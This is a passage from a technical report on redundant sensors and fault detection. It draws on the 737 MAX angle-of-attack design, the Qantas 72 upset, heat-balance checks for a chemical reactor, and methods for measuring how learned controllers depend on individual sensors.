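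Before Boeing had finished the redesign, Bergstra and Burgess wrote that they preferred a third sensor and a majority vote. They argued that with only two sensors, pilots would need simulator training for flying with MCAS switched off. The FAA eventually required simulator training, and EASA got Boeing to agree to enhance the angle-of-attack system later.

### The missing alert

The MAX was also supposed to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" on both pilots' displays when the two sensors' readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds. Boeing meant the message to be standard, but the display software had linked it to an optional gauge that shows the angle of attack. The company told the Los Angeles Times that "the feature was not activated as intended" (*Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’*, 2019). Only about a fifth of MAX buyers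 had chosen the gauge, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019), and neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian Airlines was among them.

Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017 and decided it did not affect safety. An FAA official told Reuters that the company waited 13 months before telling the agency, as Insurance Journal (2019) reported. By then Lion Air 610 had crashed. In December 2018, a Boeing review board again concluded that the fault did not affect safety, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

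EASA disagrees with Boeing and considers the missing alert to have made the accident scenarios worse. It is hard to know how much the alert would have helped the pilots. The message has no obvious connection with the stabilizer, and even its current checklist only sends the crew to the unreliable airspeed procedure, which the Lion Air first officer was already reading. The alert might have helped more the evening before the crash, when the captain could have logged it and the engineers would have known to test the angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing's view is defensible for a value that pilots rarely look at, but much less so for one that could cause the stabilizer to move.

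The alert now works on every MAX, with or without the gauge.

### Qantas 72

Having three sensors did not prevent the next accident. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) is the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's official account. One of the aircraft's three air data units, which turn sensor signals into values such as airspeed and angle of attack, began sending brief false values, or spikes, that it marked as valid.

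Two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft didn't respond. The drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three units. Angle of attack was an exception because sensor 1 was on the left side of the nose and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, the two right-hand sensors could both be wrong and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore used different logic:

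1. The computers compared the three readings 25 times a second. If one stayed too far from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. Normally they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and limited how fast this value could change.
3. If sensor 1 or 2 jumped away from the median, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the hold ended, they accepted one new average without checking it against the third sensor or limiting the change.

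The computers ignored a single short spike during the hold, but a second spike caused trouble if it was present when the hold ended. Airbus's simulations reproduced the first drop with a false reading of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3, which average about 26 degrees. Two automatic functions responded to this apparent near-stall and together moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down.

Neither spike lasted the full second the computers needed to reject the unit. The second continued for only about 0.4 seconds after the hold, but the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds because the limit on the rate of change, which was meant to soften sudden jumps, slowed the return to the correct value. A plain median of the sensor readings would have stayed near 2.3 degrees throughout.

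Airbus had added the hold to fix another problem. On a test flight in 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected sensor 1, which was right. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could rely on a remembered angle while manoeuvring. After that, the logic had to accept a fresh value. The company's safety assessment considered spikes and concluded that no failure of a single unit could defeat the new logic. The fault would not have significantly affected the older A320 design, which had no hold.

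The ATSB advises studying how different inputs affect each mode of the logic, especially when it switches modes. Testing the normal mode and the hold separately would have missed this flaw, because it arose only when the logic switched between them. Airbus corrected the flaw by removing the hold and adding a check that rejects a unit whose angle readings oscillate.

If the reactor's controller holds 85 °C for 30 seconds after a disagreement, it needs to compare the transmitters again before accepting a new reading. Repeated brief disagreements should count towards a lasting alarm. If the transmitters still disagree when the hold ends, the controller needs a defined next step, such as using the higher reading and stopping the feed.

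The same fault also shows that people need a clear procedure when they have to take over a problem from automation. The crew of flight 72 kept getting warnings but no instruction to switch off the faulty unit's air data, and no procedure covered the situation. By the time another Qantas A330 had the same fault that December, Airbus had issued a procedure, and the crew switched off the data within 28 seconds.

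### Do more sensors cause more trouble?

An engineer who prefers one good sensor could cite Qantas 72 in support, because the flaw was in the redundancy logic and a simpler system would not have had it. John Rushby, a computer scientist whom the ATSB quotes, argues that design faults become more likely as a system has more possible behaviours and interactions.

More sensors also mean more failures. At the earlier rate of one undetected failure per million hours, a plant with 200 pairs of transmitters would have a new disagreement every three or four months, too often to shut down each time. With single transmitters, the plant would have half as many of these failures, but they would go undetected.

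Boeing's new MAX software makes the two flight control computers monitor each other's trim commands. During flight tests, a warning light came on because the computers were using slightly different input data. To reduce such false warnings, Boeing had the standby computer use the active computer's elevator commands directly. A corrupted command could then affect both computers, so Boeing added another monitor to detect corrupted commands.

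Despite these drawbacks, the safety record favours redundancy. In more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, Qantas 72 was the only known case in which this flaw moved the controls. Nobody died, and even on that flight the logic filtered out almost all of the spikes. The original MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, contributed to two fatal crashes in less than five months.

The objection is much stronger against complicated selection logic than against extra sensors. Airbus used the median for most measurements and had problems where it had a good reason to use a more complicated rule. It later reviewed how the computers handled other measurements and found some smaller weaknesses, all when one of the three units was already unavailable. Designers should use the simplest rule that works and test it with a sensor missing.

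### Choosing the threshold and the delay

Healthy sensors never agree perfectly, so every comparison needs a threshold, and most also need a delay before the system acts. Widening the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors go undetected. A longer delay keeps the system from reacting to brief disturbances but gives a false reading more time to move the equipment.

Suppose the reactor runs on one transmitter and a second one checks it once a second. When both are healthy, the difference between them varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C. If each difference is independent of the one before, false alarms would occur this often:

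| Threshold | Alarm on one reading | Two in a row | Five in a row | Extra heat from an error just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | Every 22 seconds | Every 8 minutes | Every 2 months | 23% |
| 6 °C | Every 4 hours | Every 8 years | Practically never | 52% |

The last column uses the same rule of thumb for reaction rates, and assumes that the control transmitter reads low by almost the full threshold. A short delay removes most false alarms, but the table overstates this effect. In a poorly stirred vessel, a warm patch can stay near one sensor for a minute, so a five-second delay would not prevent a false alarm. The engineer would then have to use a longer delay, widen the threshold or mount the sensors closer together.

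The acceptable delay depends on how fast the function acts. In one second, MCAS can move the stabilizer only about a quarter of a degree, but in the ten seconds used for the disagreement alert, it could complete a full command. On the reactor, a false reading of 70 °C immediately closes the valve by 15 points, then by only another quarter of a point during a ten-second delay. For such sudden faults, a shorter delay doesn't help unless the controller holds the last agreed value while it waits.

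Delays also miss faults that come and go. A timer that requires five continuous seconds of disagreement will never respond to a fault that lasts four seconds and returns every ten. The monitor between the MAX's flight control computers partly avoids this problem by using a counter that can go up and down, and acting after a cumulative second of disagreement. But if such a counter falls as fast as it rises, it still misses any fault present less than half the time.

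A sensible starting point is what the process can tolerate. If a heat calculation shows that the cooling is still sufficient at 92 °C, the reactor could use a 6 °C threshold and a delay of a few seconds. If the cooling is insufficient above 87 °C, the threshold would have to be less than 2 °C, and the difference between healthy sensors would constantly exceed that. Adjusting the delay would not fix this, so the plant would need sensors that agree more closely or a controller with less authority over the valve.

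## Checking a measurement without a second instrument

A vessel may have no room for another thermometer pocket, or a second thermometer may disagree with the first too often to be useful. The plant's other instruments can still help, because physics links their readings to the one in doubt. In analytical redundancy, the system calculates what a sensor should read, subtracts that estimate from the actual reading, and acts when the difference, called the residual, passes a threshold.

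### A heat balance for the reactor

The reactor's cooling water flows through a jacket around the vessel. Suppose 10 kg of water passes through every second, entering at 32 °C and leaving at 38 °C. It takes about 4.19 kJ to warm 1 kg of water by 1 kelvin (K), which is the same size as 1 °C. The water therefore removes heat at this rate:

*Q* = 10 × 4.19 × 6 ≈ 251 kW

All that heat has to cross the vessel wall, and the bigger the temperature difference between the contents and the water, the faster it crosses. The heat-transfer coefficient gives the rate per kelvin of difference. If it is 5 kW/K for the whole wall, 251 kW needs a difference of about 50 K. The mean water temperature is 35 °C, so the contents should be at:

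*T* = 35 + 251/5 ≈ 85 °C

A reading of 70 °C gives a residual of −15 K, three times the size of a 5 K threshold. The check requires only a flow meter and two thermometers on the water, and the plant may already have these instruments.

The heat balance is most useful for detecting a steady offset that the controller has masked. If the display shows 85 °C but the contents are at 100 °C, they transfer more heat to the water than they would at 85 °C, so the estimate rises towards 100 °C and exposes the error.

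The weak point is the coefficient, which can fall as deposits build up on the wall (fouling). If fouling cuts it by 10%, to 4.5 kW/K, the same 251 kW needs a difference of 55.8 K. The formula still uses 5 kW/K, so its estimate is 5.6 K too low, and an accurate thermometer trips the 5 K threshold. Fouling can also hide a real fault. With the same 10% loss, a thermometer that reads 10 °C low differs from the estimate by only 4.4 K, so it passes.

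Small errors in the water thermometers also affect the estimate. If the thermometers overstate the 6 K rise by half a kelvin, the estimate shifts by about 4 K.

The formula also assumes a steady state, in which the water carries away heat as fast as heat crosses the wall. This isn't true just after a change. When the reading drops to 70 °C, the controller closes the valve from 50% to 35%, and flow falls to 7 kg/s if it follows valve position. The water already in the jacket is still only 6 K warmer than when it entered, so the formula gives 176 kW and a reactor temperature of 70 °C, which briefly matches the false reading. The estimate returns to 85 °C only after the slower water has warmed by about 8 K.

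An engineer can avoid this by comparing the reading with the estimate before the controller acts on it, and by holding the valve still during any delay. A more elaborate model can account for the heat stored in the water and the metal. Neither method helps once the valve is fully shut, because the water has stopped flowing and its temperature rise no longer indicates how much heat is leaving.

### Simpler checks

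A range check needs no heat balance. It rejects physically impossible values, even if the electronics accept them. While the contents are heating the 32 °C water, they can't be colder than the water, so a reading of 20 °C must be false. But a false reading of 35 °C would pass, and it is low enough to shut the half-open valve at once. The engineer could raise the lower limit to 60 °C during normal running, but a false reading of 70 °C would still pass.

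A rate-of-change check rejects readings that change too fast. Suppose the vessel holds 5 tonnes of liquid, and each kilogram gives up 3 kJ as it cools by 1 K. Even if the reaction stopped, removing 251 kW would cool the contents by only 1 °C a minute, so a drop of 15 °C in a few seconds must be a fault. The check must keep the sensor marked as rejected, because the next reading is also 70 °C and shows no change.

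A stuck sensor passes both of these checks. To catch it, the system needs an expected-response check, which tests whether the reading changes after an event that should change it. For example, when operators start the feed, the reaction should warm the contents within a few minutes. If the reading stays flat, the sensor may be stuck.

| Check | Sudden drop to 70 °C | Slow drift to 15 °C low | Stuck at 85 °C |
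|---|---|---|---|
| Range, 60 °C and above | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Rate of change, 2 °C a minute | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Expected response | Probably misses it | Misses it | Catches it at the next suitable event |
| Heat balance, 5 K threshold | Catches it before the valve moves | Catches it partway through | Catches it once the contents are more than 5 °C from 85 °C |

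The same approach works for other quantities. For instance, the flow into a tank minus the flow out should match the change in level. But errors in this balance add up. If one flow meter reads 10 kg/s with an error of 1%, the calculated contents are wrong by 360 kg after an hour, so the system has to reset the balance regularly against a reliable reference.

### When the estimate depends on the suspect sensor

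Engineers can also fit a model to past data instead of deriving one from physics. This model, often called a soft sensor, predicts one measurement from the others and may be anything from a weighted sum to a neural network. It can capture effects that nobody has a good equation for. However, it is reliable only in conditions similar to those in its data, and a dangerous upset may be unlike anything in the plant's records.

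Both kinds of estimate can lose their independence, most obviously when they are fitted to a sensor that is already wrong. If the reactor's thermometer read 3 °C low throughout the months that supplied the data, the soft sensor will also predict values 3 °C low, and the residual will be zero because it can show only what has changed since the fit.

Physical formulas have the same problem, because somebody has to measure the heat-transfer coefficient. Fouling changes the coefficient, so the plant has to keep updating it, and the easiest way is to calculate it from the reactor thermometer. If that thermometer reads 70 °C when the contents are at 85 °C, the calculation gives 7.2 kW/K, and the updated formula then also gives a reactor temperature of 70 °C. An alert engineer would notice that the coefficient had risen, which fouling can't cause. A smaller error is much harder to spot, because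 a thermometer that slowly drifts low can cancel the effect of fouling and leave the calculated coefficient unchanged. To keep the check independent, technicians should update the coefficient with a separate, recently calibrated thermometer.

Estimators that continually correct themselves towards the reading, such as the widely used Kalman filter, can also miss a slow drift. Suppose an estimator moves a tenth of the way towards the reading every minute, and the sensor drifts by 0.1 °C a minute. The estimate follows about 1 °C behind the reading. After two and a half hours the sensor is wrong by 15 °C, but the residual has stayed well below 5 K.

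The least obvious way for a soft sensor to depend on the thermometer it checks is through the controller. A soft sensor fitted to plant records may rely heavily on the cooling valve's position, which predicts the temperature reading very well because the controller calculates the position from that reading. When the reading falsely drops, the controller closes the valve, and the soft sensor's estimate drops too. Leaving the thermometer out of the soft sensor's inputs doesn't prevent this. The engineer also has to exclude any input that depends on the thermometer's reading, or include enough physics in the model to separate cause from effect.

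### Boeing's five monitors

Airliners offer a recent large-scale example of analytical redundancy. As redesigned in 2020, MCAS compares the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack vanes, the small pivoting blades that measure the angle, and switches off if they disagree. But Curtis Ewbank, who exposed several MAX design flaws as a Boeing engineer, objected that the air data, stall warning and display systems would all still respond to a false angle, AirInsight reported.

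EASA had a similar concern. It found that successive versions of the 737 had become increasingly dependent on angle-of-attack data, and that the design relied heavily on the crew to manage a failed vane. The agency asked Boeing to consider a third sensor, according to FlightGlobal, but Boeing decided against it after a feasibility study. Separate computers read the two existing vanes, so adding a third would have taken a lot of engineering. Boeing agreed instead to improve how the aircraft detects and handles false readings.

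The result is the enhanced angle-of-attack system, which the FAA certified as part of the largest MAX, the 737-10, on 20 October 2026. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) explains that engineers began with how the vanes should behave in particular phases of flight. They built five software monitors to check for that behaviour and describe three of them:

- At takeoff, the vanes should swing briefly to a high angle as the nose comes up and the aircraft lifts off.
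- Soon after takeoff, once the aircraft has enough speed, the airflow should push the vanes back to near zero.
- After a bird strike, a damaged vane can swing to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice. The monitor looks for this pattern.

The two takeoff monitors are expected-response checks, and they work well because the event they rely on occurs on almost every flight. The miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610 should have failed the near-zero test, probably while the flaps were still down and MCAS was inactive. The bird-strike monitor instead checks for one kind of damage by combining an extreme reading with electrical evidence that doesn't depend on the angle.

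If a monitor finds a fault, the system stops the false data from reaching other equipment or replaces it with a default value. The pilots see an "AOA FAIL" message that identifies the failed side, which the older "AOA DISAGREE" message could not do. The new message can also appear for both sides at once, according to a draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*, which sets out pilot training for the 737. This suggests that the monitors can judge each vane separately, which would be useful if a common cause damaged both.

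The upgrade also includes switches that silence a false stall warning like those on the accident flights.

### Whether the system is a third source

Press reports often describe the new system as a third source of angle-of-attack data. Aviation Week's *Boeing 737-10 Safety Changes Unveiled As Flight Tests Ramp Up* describes it as a synthetic sensor that derives an angle from five aircraft parameters and compares that angle with the vanes' readings. Broderick (2023), in *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits*, calls the system a third source and then explains that five software monitors track the two vanes.

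An aircraft can calculate its angle of attack without a vane. In steady flight through still air with the wings level, the angle of attack equals the angle of the nose above the horizon minus the angle of climb. If the nose points up 8 degrees and the aircraft climbs at 5 degrees, the angle of attack is 3 degrees. Ewbank recommended adding an inertial signal of this kind, similar to one on the Boeing 787. Rising or sinking air makes the calculation wrong. At 250 knots, a 10-knot updraft changes the true angle by about 2.3 degrees, so such an estimate could easily reveal errors as large as those in the accidents, but not small ones.

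The regulators' documents support describing the system as a set of monitors. EASA calls the project an "AOA Integrity Enhancement" and says it aims to reduce the crew's workload after a single failure and make the system more reliable. It does not mention a third angle. The FAA's draft lists the system's changes to the cockpit as the failure message, the warning switches and an indication that a pilot has used them, with no third reading.

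The confusion probably comes partly from the word "synthetic", which US law uses for the system. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) repeats the word without explaining how the system works. The regulators don't publish the internal logic, so their documents don't rule out that one of the monitors calculates an angle for its own use. But nothing in them shows that the aircraft can fly on such an angle when a vane fails.

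This affects how much redundancy an engineer should credit the system with. With three independent readings, the aircraft could take the median and still have two sensors to compare after one failed. With two vanes and five monitors, if one vane fails, the monitors can still check the other, but no second angle-of-attack sensor can confirm its reading. That seems acceptable for the 737 because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, but it would be weaker protection for a function the aircraft needed at all times.

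### The deadlines for other aircraft

The law behind the upgrade is section 501 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023. It let the FAA certify the last two MAX models without a modern crew-alerting system, and in return required safety improvements across the whole MAX fleet, as Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* explains. Both deadlines run from the certification of the 737-10:

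- From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate, which every new aircraft needs, to a 737 MAX whose design lacks the enhanced system and a way to silence stall and overspeed warnings.
- From October 2029, nobody may operate a 737 MAX without them.

Ryan (2026) gives the same dates in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. According to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, the rules cover all five MAX models but not older 737s, and Boeing has to pay. Broderick reports that Boeing began installing the wiring on new aircraft in 2022, which should make the retrofit easier.

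Until 2029, some pilots may fly aircraft with the system one day and without it the next. In its draft, the FAA finds that pilots can learn the system through self-study, such as a bulletin or a manual revision. Its evaluators did not test the switch from an equipped aircraft back to an unequipped one, though the draft requires training on how the checklists differ. Pilots who get used to a clear failure message may find it harder to manage without one than pilots who never had it.

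### How much past failures can prove

Boeing tested the monitors by simulating failures in flight, and a test pilot reports that the monitors caught them every time. Engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for angle-of-attack sensor failures. They concluded that at least one monitor would have caught each failure they found.

The number of failures, which Boeing doesn't give, matters more for detection than the number of flights. If the monitors miss a fraction *p* of failures, the chance that they catch *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When this chance falls below 5%, an engineer can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. The highest plausible miss rate is therefore about 3/*n*. If the monitors caught all of 20 failures, they could still miss up to about 14% of failures. If they caught all 216 sensor problems in CNN's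 count, they could miss up to about 1.4%.

Even that calculation assumes that future failures will resemble past ones, and that the engineers did not adjust the monitors to fit the same records. If they did, a perfect score partly reflects that fitting. A fairer test would tune the monitors on failures up to a given year and then try them on later ones. The search may also have missed some failures. If the engineers looked for flights on which the two vanes disagreed, they would not have found a case like XL Airways 888T, where two sensors froze at almost the same angle.

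The simulated failures have a similar limit, because engineers can insert only the faults they think of. In August 2026, the FAA proposed new heaters for angle-of-attack sensors on 737s from the 1980s and 1990s because of a problem on the MD-90, which uses related sensors. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Fix For Freezing 737 AOA Sensors* (2026) explains that vanes had frozen as MD-90s accelerated at the top of their climb, because some sensors did not produce enough heat.

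A frozen vane is a useful test of the reasoning, though the problem does not concern the MAX. A vane that freezes at the top of the climb has already passed both takeoff checks. If it sticks at a believable angle while its heating current still flows, the bird-strike monitor would not detect it. One of the other two monitors might, and comparing the vanes would reveal the fault if only one froze. If both froze at similar angles, neither the comparison nor the three monitors Boeing describes would clearly help.

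A monitor can also make the opposite error and reject a correct reading. Millions of past flights are good evidence that this is rare in ordinary flight, but they provide little evidence about flight close to a stall, where the vanes matter most, because very few airline flights get there. A monitor that mistook a correct high angle for a fault could remove the stall warning when the crew needed it. Simulator and flight tests near the stall are much better evidence on this point than any number of routine flight records.

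We should therefore trust some monitors more than others to catch new failures. The takeoff checks test the vane's response itself, so they should catch anything that stops it from moving properly, even if engineers have not seen the cause before. The bird-strike monitor is more specific, and we should trust it less to catch faults it was not written for. We should also trust all the monitors less with faults that begin hours after takeoff. Their first test will come in airline service, where every vane failure on an equipped aircraft will be one that the engineers had not seen when they designed the monitors.

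## Finding out which sensors a learned controller depends on

A learned controller passes sensor readings through a network of thousands or millions of numerical weights, so an engineer can't tell which sensors it depends on by reading the code. The engineer has to alter the inputs and measure how the controller's behavior changes.

### Why three inputs are not a vote

Suppose the cooled reactor's owner installs a learned controller and connects three thermometers to it. The wiring looks the same as for median selection, but nobody has written a rule for what to do when the readings disagree. Training determines how much each reading counts, and records from a plant running normally contain almost no disagreements to learn from.

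In the simplest case, the network works with a weighted sum of the readings:

*T* = *w*₁*T*₁ + *w*₂*T*₂ + *w*₃*T*₃

If the three readings agree exactly throughout training, any weights that sum to one fit equally well, whether they are equal or use only the first sensor. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) makes this argument for any information that two sources share. Every split of the weight gives no error on clean data, but a lopsided split makes the result vulnerable to a fault in one source.

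The training method determines which of these splits the controller learns. Ordinary least squares divides the weight equally, as Kim and Ghosh note, but only if the readings enter on the same scale. A careless choice of units can therefore create a dominant sensor. If the first reading enters at three times the scale of the others, the least-squares solution with the smallest weights gives it three times the weight. Each unit of that weight has three times the effect, so the first sensor has nine-elevenths of the influence, or 82%.

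Real sensors differ slightly, so training can give one of them more weight than the others. Suppose the three thermometers have independent random noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 °C. The most accurate weights are proportional to one over the square of each standard deviation, or about 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

If the best sensor then reads 15 °C low, the weighted temperature falls by 12.3 °C. With equal weights it would fall by 5 °C, and a median would move by no more than the spread of the two good sensors. In normal running, the noise is about 0.145 °C with either equal weights or a median, and the accurate weights reduce it to 0.09 °C. That reduction would hardly affect the plant, but it would improve a score based on healthy data. Training for accuracy can thus create single-sensor dependence in a controller with three working sensors.

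### Where the linear example stops

A weighted sum has one fixed weight per sensor, but a deep network's sensitivity to one reading can depend on all the other readings. It might rely on one thermometer during start-up and another in steady running. A network could learn to compute a median, but training does not favor this if the readings always agree. Such a network is extrapolating when one thermometer reads 70 °C and the others 85 °C, and two networks that are equally accurate on normal data may respond quite differently.

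A deep network doesn't always depend most on its most accurate input. In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared learned robot controllers, or policies, that used only cameras with policies that also received the position of the robot's gripper and how far it was open. The policies with the extra input performed 15.8% worse.

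Lu and colleagues argue that training favours whichever input reduces the error fastest. When a gripper closes, the camera image changes by only a few pixels, but the gripper reading changes directly. The network then relies on that reading and learns too little from the images, even though only the images show where the objects are.

Researchers tested sensor dependence on an assembly task by running a camera-only policy and replacing it with a two-input policy for ten steps at a time. The replacement made little difference while the arm continued a movement, but it noticeably worsened performance when the robot had to locate the next part. An average measure of dependence would hide this difference.

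### Five ways to interfere with a sensor

**Removing a channel.** The engineer replaces the reading with a fixed value and records how much worse the controller performs. The result depends heavily on the value chosen. On the reactor, 0 °C would be a severe fault, while the usual 85 °C might look normal. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs to learned controllers, sets readings to zero at random to imitate a failing sensor or lost telemetry. This produces combinations of readings that the controller has rarely encountered, so part of the drop in performance may come from their unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of the sensor's information.

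Removing one sensor at a time can also miss a shared dependence. If either of two thermometers is enough, removing each in turn does no harm, but the controller fails when both are removed. Engineers therefore need to remove pairs too, and eight sensors make 28 pairs. Retraining the controller without a sensor shows whether some controller could work without it, but the one already in the plant may still depend on it.

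A controller can depend on one sensor even when another provides the same information. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two large robot models, π0.5 and GR00T, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One camera was on the robot's wrist and another showed the whole scene. When the researchers hid the objects from the wrist camera, the models completed at most 2.7% of simulated tasks, even though the scene camera still showed every object.

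To **shuffle** a sensor's readings, the engineer replaces each one with a reading from another randomly chosen time, which keeps every value realistic. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, this adds error in proportion to the square of the sensor's weight. Shuffling a thermometer with nine times the weight of another would therefore add 81 times as much error, if both readings vary equally.

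The method is much less reliable for neural networks with correlated inputs. Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known formula with ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. Shuffling ranked those two above three others with the same true influence, because it forced the network to extrapolate. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) warns that shuffling can produce "impossible data", such as children who are retired. Redundant thermometers are almost perfectly correlated, so this problem affects them badly.

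For fault testing, though, impossible combinations can be useful because failed sensors produce them. For example, a failed sensor could result in readings of 70, 85 and 85 °C, which are impossible on a healthy reactor. The more serious weakness of shuffling is that the errors it introduces can be too small. If the recorded temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, a shuffled reading is typically wrong by only about 0.7 °C, so the test doesn't show how the controller would respond to an error of 15 °C. Shuffled readings also jump at every step, whereas many real faults persist.

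**Adding a bias**, either constant or slowly growing, most closely imitates a valid but wrong reading. The engineer has to choose the bias's size and direction, so one test is not enough. For the reactor, a sensible sweep would run from 50 °C below the true temperature to 50 °C above it, in several operating conditions. It would still miss common-cause failures unless the engineer also biased several sensors together.

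The test should record effects on the process as well as on the controller's commands. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a building where a simple written rule, not a learned controller, increased ventilation when carbon dioxide reached a threshold. At eight times the normal sensor drift, 7% of the rule's decisions differed from those of a controller with perfect information, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed.

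That result is reassuring only for controllers with similarly little influence over the outcome. Even with perfect information, the extra ventilation only reduced the share of time above the threshold from 48% to 41%. A learned controller that can shut off a reactor's cooling could do serious harm with far fewer wrong decisions.

Freezing a sensor's output at its last reading imitates a stuck sensor, and the effect can take time to appear. When Suh and colleagues froze the wrist camera, the direction of the robot's movements stayed almost identical to normal for the first 20 steps, or one second, so a test of that length would have shown no dependence on the camera. Between steps 50 and 79, the direction bore almost no relation to normal.

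Freezing a camera's image also affects a controller differently from blanking it. With the wrist camera blank from the start, π0.5 completed 21.3% of one set of tasks and knocked other objects out of place in 5.3% of attempts. With the camera frozen from the start, it completed none and disturbed other objects in 42.7% of attempts. When the freeze began only after the gripper had closed, the model completed 69.3% of the tasks.

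An engineer learns nothing from a freeze test while the true value is constant. If a reactor is holding steady at 85 °C, a thermometer stuck at 85 °C is still correct, so the engineer should freeze the reading just before a start-up or a change in the feed.

**Computing gradients.** A gradient is the rate at which the controller's output changes as one input changes. Computers can calculate the gradients for all the sensors at once, so this method needs the least computation. For a weighted sum, the gradients are the weights.

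A deep network's gradient describes only how it responds to small changes around the current reading, so it can badly understate the effect of a large error. Suppose the cooling valve is half open and, near 85 °C, the learned controller closes it by 0.2 percentage points for each degree that one thermometer drops. At that rate, a 15 °C error would close the valve by 3 points. But the training data also include start-ups, when the contents are cold and the valve is shut. If the network has learned to treat any reading below 75 °C as a start-up, an error that lowers the reading to 70 °C will close the valve by all 50 points.

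The mistake can also go the other way if the network's response flattens out for large errors. Adding up the gradients along the path from 85 to 70 °C gives the exact change in the output, but it is easier to feed in 70 °C and observe the change directly.

In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) found that gradients ranked the sensors in nearly the same order across several versions of a controller for a tokamak, a type of fusion device. A stable ranking helps in choosing which sensors to test first, but it still describes only the effect of small changes.

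### Measuring with the loop closed

The engineer can apply any of these changes to recorded data and compare the controller's commands with the originals. This is an open-loop test, because the commands do not affect the next reading. In operation, commands affect later readings, so a small error in one command can lead to readings that were absent from the controller's training data.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Let It Be Simple*, found a large gap between tests on recorded demonstrations and tests in which the policy controls a simulated robot. They removed the input that gives the robot's own position and grip. On recorded demonstrations, the policy without this input was about as accurate as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times its error. When it controlled the robot, it succeeded 2% to 44% of the time across four sets of tasks, compared with 85% to 99.6% for the full policy.

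The researchers then restarted the simulation just before the failed attempts to grasp an object. From there, the full policy succeeded in 94.4% of attempts and the reduced one in 5.6%. The situations were therefore recoverable, and the reduced policy usually failed because it lacked the input. The recordings could not show this because they contain only robots that are on course.

The reactor shows the same problem. Suppose the weighted temperature feeds the control rule given at the start of the report, which keeps adjusting the valve until its input reads 85 °C. Suppose also that the best thermometer either always reads 15 °C low or sticks at 70 °C. Both faults initially give the same reading, so a brief open-loop test cannot distinguish them. The table shows how hot the contents would have to be before the controller stopped reducing the cooling.

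| How the controller combines the readings | Best sensor always 15 °C low | Best sensor stuck at 70 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09 | 97 °C | 152 °C |
| Equal weights | 90 °C | 92.5 °C |
| Median | About 85 °C | About 85 °C |

When the sensor is stuck, the other two have to make up the whole difference, and their weights are so small that they can do it only at 152 °C. The reaction would probably run away long before that, so an engineer would run this test on a simulator.

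Published fault benchmarks do not always cover closed-loop effects. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) tests prediction models with noise, drift, stuck readings and missing data, but excludes closed-loop effects from the score by design. That is reasonable for a forecast that doesn't control equipment, but a good score would not be enough to approve the same network as a controller.

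### Tracking dependence during training

Ideally, engineers would spot a dominant sensor before training ends. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, tried this on a real two-armed robot. The robot's policy received images from three cameras, a written instruction and the arm motors' currents, which reflect contact with objects. They trained it on 100 human demonstrations for each of six tasks, such as closing a zipper or pulling out a plug.

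The method estimated the dependence from attention, the weights with which this type of network mixes pieces of its input. At each training step, it calculated what share of the attention went to vision, language and motor currents. A term in the training score rewarded an even split. For part of the training, the method also hid the input with the largest share, in up to 60% of the examples.

The researchers compared this method with ordinary training and with a version that hid a randomly chosen input and did not reward an even split. In the vision-loss trials, the robot had a 10% chance of losing all three cameras each time it planned its next few movements.

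| Training method | Vision's share of attention at the end | Successes with all inputs | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Largest of the three | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Hide the dominant input | 0.37 | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Hide a random input | 0.95 | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

With the targeted method, language's share ended at 0.29 and motor currents' at 0.34. The reward for an even split had produced these shares before the method began hiding inputs. Vision's share dropped to 0.19 while the method was hiding inputs and returned to 0.37 when the hiding stopped.

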